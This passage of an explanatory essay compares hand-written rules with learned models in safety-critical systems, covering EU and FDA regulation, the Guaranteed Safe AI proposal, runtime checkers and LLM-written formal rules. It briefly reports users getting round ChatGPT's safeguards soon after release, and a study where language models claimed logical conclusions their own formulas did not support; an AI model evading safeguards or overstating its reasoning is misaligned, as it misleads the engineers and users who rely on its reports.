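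The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is by being a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. The adviser could well qualify if it helps protect a plant that supplies a city with heat. The Act exempts systems that only do minor or preparatory work, but a program that recommends closing a safety valve would probably not qualify for the exemption.

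The main duties would apply to the adviser roughly like this:

| Duty | For the coolant adviser |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable dangers and misuse, such as a stuck gauge, and test the precautions |
| Data quality | Meet the rules for test data; the rules for training data don't apply |
| Technical documentation | Describe the rules, the engine, the design choices and the tests |
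| Logging | Record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened |
| Instructions | State the expected accuracy and the known limits, such as maintenance work |
| Human oversight | Let operators understand and override the program, and warn them about relying on it too much |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and cope with errors, faults and attacks |

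The Act distinguishes rules from learned models most clearly in its requirement on data, and nearly everything else applies equally to both. The maker would also need a quality management system and would have to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. For this kind of infrastructure, it could assess its own compliance without an outside body. The plant would have to assign competent people to oversee the adviser. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

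None of this binds the adviser's maker yet. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to aircraft, but EU institutions must take those duties into account when they write aviation rules.

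Following IEC 61508 wouldn't automatically satisfy EU law. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has formally recognised for a particular law, is legally presumed to meet that law's matching requirements. According to the consultancy Gofore (2025), IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. The documents produced for IEC 61508 would still be useful, since a company that has specified its safety functions and validated the adviser during maintenance has already done much of the Act's risk management.

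### When medical software escapes review

American law on medical software doesn't distinguish between rules and learned models at all. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from a monitoring device;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
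- it supports or provides recommendations to health professionals, as opposed to patients;
- it lets those professionals review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions can be a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates according to its risk. The conditions are legally binding, but the FDA's guidance on interpreting them, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is advisory. Among other changes, the January 2026 revision of the guidance relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

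Hand-written rules have an advantage under the last condition, because the program can show which rule it used and which facts about the patient matched. ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser, might well escape regulation today. It is less clear whether MYCIN's advice on meningitis would. MYCIN explained its reasoning, but meningitis can kill quickly, and the FDA doubts that doctors can review a recommendation independently when they have to act at once. Johnson makes a similar argument about pilots in an emergency.

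The reminder to test the thyroid of patients taking amiodarone would probably also meet all four conditions, because it used ordinary records, was meant for doctors and gave a reason they could check in seconds. The FDA would then have had no role in reviewing it. But doctors can only review a recommendation that appears, and those reminders had stopped without anybody noticing.

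## Are hand-written rules safer than learned models?

Unlike a hand-written system, a learned model can't show a doctor the rule behind its advice. Its behaviour depends on numbers, often billions, that a computer adjusted until its outputs fitted a set of examples. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, are learned models.

Suppose the coolant plant's engineers train a small network on ten years of sensor records. It might learn that low pressure with normal flow usually meant a stuck gauge, a possibility that whoever wrote rule 1 never considered. But if the network closes the valve at the wrong moment, engineers who look inside it for the cause will find thousands of numbers, none of which stands for "leak".

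### What readable rules offer

If a rule-based system wrongly closes a valve, engineers can find the rule responsible, correct it, and list the other rules that use the same facts. Retraining a neural network to correct one mistake changes many weights at once and can spoil answers that were previously correct. Engineers can also prove some properties of a rule base, as Rushby did with a rule base for bagging groceries.

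These advantages shrink as the number of rules grows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the rules that determine who may do what in a cloud computing system. Administrators can read every line of such a policy but often struggle to verify that it permits exactly what they intend. In a user study, people reviewing a policy change got the hardest part right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they used a tool that works out and describes which requests the policy allows. Language models could not replace the tool because they explained policies fluently but reasoned about them imprecisely.

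This result partly supports both sides. People couldn't understand the rules just by reading them, but the tool could analyse the whole policy because it was in a formal language. The main advantage of rules may be that machines can analyse them, rather than that people can read them.

For some tasks, nobody can write adequate rules. A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians in camera images, and people can't explain how they do this themselves. Being easy to read doesn't make a rule base safer if it misses pedestrians.

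### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious recent argument for explicit knowledge doesn't require anyone to write the whole system by hand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They gave the example of ChatGPT, whose developer evaluated it for months, only for users to get round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Above some level of risk, they want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

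- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the coolant plant, the world model would contain equations for flow and heat and describe how a gauge can fail. The specification might limit the probability that the circuit overheats in any hour. The verifier would have to show that the controller stays within that limit in every situation the world model allows. The controller could be three rules or a neural network, because only the world model and the specification need to be open to inspection.

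Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide. The weakest world models leave their assumptions implicit in training data. Stronger ones are causal models fully audited by experts, or models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written limits on a few properties, to a statement of everything people might want.

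Engineers already write world models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of an economy or a human user will have to be learned from data or written by a language model. This would put learned components inside the part meant to guard against them, so the experts' audit would matter a great deal.

The guarantee also weakens over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A coolant controller that acts once a second takes 3,600 steps an hour. For 99% confidence over one hour, ε must be below about 3 in a million.

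### The critics and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticized the idea of a good enough world model. He said that proposals involving biology would require something like a thousand years of progress, since researchers don't know what much of human RNA does.

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, it can give 50 degrees as an upper bound on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. Likewise, a model for screening viruses could reject any virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and she conceded that the wider defence she had in mind was beyond current capabilities.

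Another co-author, Steve Omohundro, proposed in a comment on Ammann's essay that a safety board list the DNA sequences a synthesiser may make, and that the machine refuse all others. The machine would then only have to compare sequences with the list, leaving the difficult biological judgments to the board.

The disagreement is largely about whether such caution leaves anything useful. A model of the coolant plant in which any gauge can show any value at any time is sound, but no controller that relies on gauges could be proved safe with it. Another commenter, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, found it "risible" to claim that people could build sound models and use them to prove something worthwhile. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it.

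The same critic thought that monitoring a system during operation was an excellent idea but would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This argument is weak because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and a monitor can detect when the controlled system departs from that model. The objection is fair as a complaint about the name, since "guaranteed safe" suggests more than a conditional guarantee can deliver. At least one researcher who works on the approach has called the name a misnomer.

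Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out that the proposal's specification can contain probabilities, so the approach aims for a measurable limit on harm, though some critics have read it as a promise of zero failures.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answered that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this shows only that the AI would have such a model, which might be spread across billions of numbers that people couldn't read or check. Their stronger answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

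Ammann didn't consider the proposal promising for chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She thought it better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, which people understand scientifically.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme based on these ideas since 2024. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that ARIA had cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving faster than he had expected. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind such checks had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity.

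The best evidence that proof works in practice comes from formal software verification. In an American defence research programme, formally verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a manned helicopter. But the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with its size. Ammann hopes that AI will do most of this work, so that people would mainly need to audit the specifications and assumptions, which is also where the proof about grocery bags was vulnerable.

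### Written rules that check a learned model

A smaller version of the idea puts a learned model in charge most of the time and surrounds it with written rules. Here is how it might work in the coolant plant:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes an action, such as keeping the valve closed.
2. A checking program uses the world model to predict the result.
3. If the plant would remain in a state from which a simple backup controller could rescue it, the checker allows the action.
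4. Otherwise the backup takes over and opens the valve.
5. A monitor compares the plant's behaviour with the prediction, and also calls the backup if they differ too much.

Suppose the temperature must not exceed 100 degrees and rises by 3 degrees per step while the valve is closed. After the backup opens the valve, the temperature rises by another 3 degrees before it falls, so the backup can keep the plant within the limit from any temperature up to 97. At 94 degrees, the checker allows one more step with the valve closed, because that leads to 97. At 95, it blocks that step, because the temperature would reach 98 and then peak at 101 even with the backup. The engineers don't need to understand the network, and the checker only has to look a couple of steps ahead.

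The weak point is now the measurement. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, the checker receives a reading of 94 when the true temperature is 99, and it allows a step that takes the circuit to 102, even though the rule and the arithmetic are both correct. IEC's "safety bag" and any other check that depends on a reading have the same limitation.

For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks rules for lawful and safe driving, with a monitor and a backup system that follows a smaller set of safety rules. A rule against hitting pedestrians is easy to write in terms of positions and speeds, but the positions come from learned networks, whose task is much harder than reading a thermometer. If the networks miss a pedestrian, the monitor checks the car's plan against an empty road and approves it.

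Combining different types of sensors can reduce the risk of missing a pedestrian. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But heavy snow could blind both sensors at once, and they would then miss the same pedestrians far more often.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks confidentiality agreements by converting a company's policy into formal rules and a list of small questions about the text. A language model answers the questions, and a separate program applies the rules to the answers. This is better than asking the model for a single verdict because a reviewer can examine each answer separately. But if the model misreads a clause, the program will apply the rules to a wrong answer, even if the rules themselves are correct.

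Some systems give the learned model rules without enforcing them. *VERAFI* (2025), which handles financial questions, puts formal rules into the model's instructions as guidance but doesn't apply them to the finished answer, so the model can still break them.

A more radical option is to turn the learned model into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted it into a Python program, and researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. He called this a toy example. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the task, which exists for addition but not for recognizing pedestrians.

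### Language models that write the rules

Language models may also reduce the labour of writing rules, which limited expert systems from the start. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), for example, uses a language model and a solver to check a chatbot's answers. The language model reads a policy document, lists the relevant facts, and writes the policy as formulas. It then translates each question and answer into the same notation. The solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then tests the answer against the policy.

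The solver reasons correctly about the formulas it receives, so most of the risk lies in translating the requirements into formulas. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies the method to requirements such as limits on a bolus, a dose of medicine given all at once. If the solver rejects a formula as badly formed, the system returns the error message to the language model, which tries again. This fixes the formula's syntax but can't show that the formula matches the meaning of the requirement.

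Suppose a requirement limits a pump to 400 millilitres "in any hour", and the pump delivers 300 at 9:50 and another 300 at 10:10. The pump is within the limit if "hour" means a clock hour, but over it if "hour" means any 60 minutes. A language model may use one reading without flagging the ambiguity, and the solver will then prove things about a rule that nobody intended. The system therefore screens requirements for ambiguity before it translates them.

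How often do translations succeed? *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports scores for formal rules that language models wrote in several notations. The F1 scores here fall when rules give false positives or miss true ones, and 1 is perfect. These are the results when the models reasoned step by step first:

| Notation | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| CPMpy, a Python library for constraints | 0.991 | 0.984 |
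| PySAT, a Python toolkit for logical formulas | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics | 0.873 | 0.871 |
| DIMACS, a bare format that refers to facts by number | 0.715 | 0.687 |

The same model could perform almost perfectly or quite poorly, depending on the notation. Gemma's score with PySAT also fell from 0.900 to 0.770 when the instructions did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The reported syntax error rates are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests a small set of tasks, so the ranking is more informative than the third decimal place. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) likewise reports that the reliability of such translations depends critically on prompting, and recommends checking them against independent constraints.

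*FOL-Proof* (2026) attempts such a check. It uses a separate linguistic analysis to derive the possible meanings of a sentence, and certifies a translation only if the translation is logically equivalent to one of them. It can also abstain. The certificate depends on every derived meaning being a legitimate reading of the sentence, so someone still has to trust the step from language to logic.

Some documents are hard to translate fully into formal logic. A plant manual, for example, might combine an exact temperature limit with an instruction to act "without undue delay". According to *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), systems that translate everything once and then run a solver can't naturally handle such mixtures. The paper's alternative leaves some conditions as text, which a language model judges while the solver runs. This covers more of the document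 but loses some of the certainty that a solver provides.

### A comparison on contracts

Direct comparisons of hand-written rules, learned models and combinations of the two on the same safety-critical task are hard to find. The closest recent study concerns confidentiality agreements and doesn't include hand-written rules. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five language models whether a contract passage supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. They relabelled examples from an existing collection by strict logic and added variants, for a total of 610 examples.

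The study compared three main methods. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, the model translated the passage and the statement into logic and worked out the answer itself. In the third, the model made the same translation, but a solver called Z3 worked out the answer. To test for support, Z3 checks for a situation in which the passage is true and the statement is false. If there is none, the passage supports the statement.

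| Language model | Direct answer correct | Model's answer from its own formulas correct | Solver's answer correct | Solver programs that remained unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

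With two of the models, the solver method scored below the 48% that always answering "neither" would have scored. Many of the errors came from programs that still wouldn't run after three attempts at repair. Only Claude did better with the solver than by answering directly. The task was also hard for people, since two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

The kinds of error matter more for safety. With every model, the solver was less likely than the direct answer to report support that the contract didn't provide, but more likely to miss support that did exist. False reports of support fell from 20.3% of all examples to 3.9% for Claude, while missed support rose from 6.5% to 18.1% for GPT-OSS. The solver treats anything missing from the formulas as unknown, while the language models tend to fill gaps with plausible assumptions. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because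 the listed errors for Claude with the solver add up to 12%, less than half of its overall error rate of 25.5%.

Wang and colleagues also warn against the second method, even though it was the most accurate for three models. The models often reported a definite logical result when the solver, given the same formulas, found that nothing followed. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without the invalid cases). A user who saw the formulas and the conclusion might reasonably believe that the conclusion followed from them, which makes this worse for a safety engineer than an open guess.

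### When each argument holds

Hand-written rules are probably safer than learned models when a few reliable measurements describe the situation, an engineer can state precisely what must never happen, and the rule base is small or regular enough for a tool to analyse as a whole. Suitable examples include an upper limit on a circuit's temperature and a list of permitted DNA sequences, if somebody competent maintains the list.

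The safety case for learned models is stronger when the input is an image or ordinary language, or when the possible causes of trouble are too varied for experts to list. Developers need many representative cases with known answers, and operating conditions have to stay close to test conditions. These requirements are realistic for sorting routine scans, but much less so for a reactor accident that has never happened. Lack of experience also limits a rule-based program, since whoever writes the rules has to imagine the accident.

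A hand-written check around a learned model is most useful when it has its own source of information and a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a driverless car, but it isn't possible for an airliner in flight. In the coolant plant, the engineers have to decide whether a leak or overheating is worse before they can choose a fallback. If a language model translated the rules, someone who knows the plant still has to compare each rule with the original text and look for anything the text left out.
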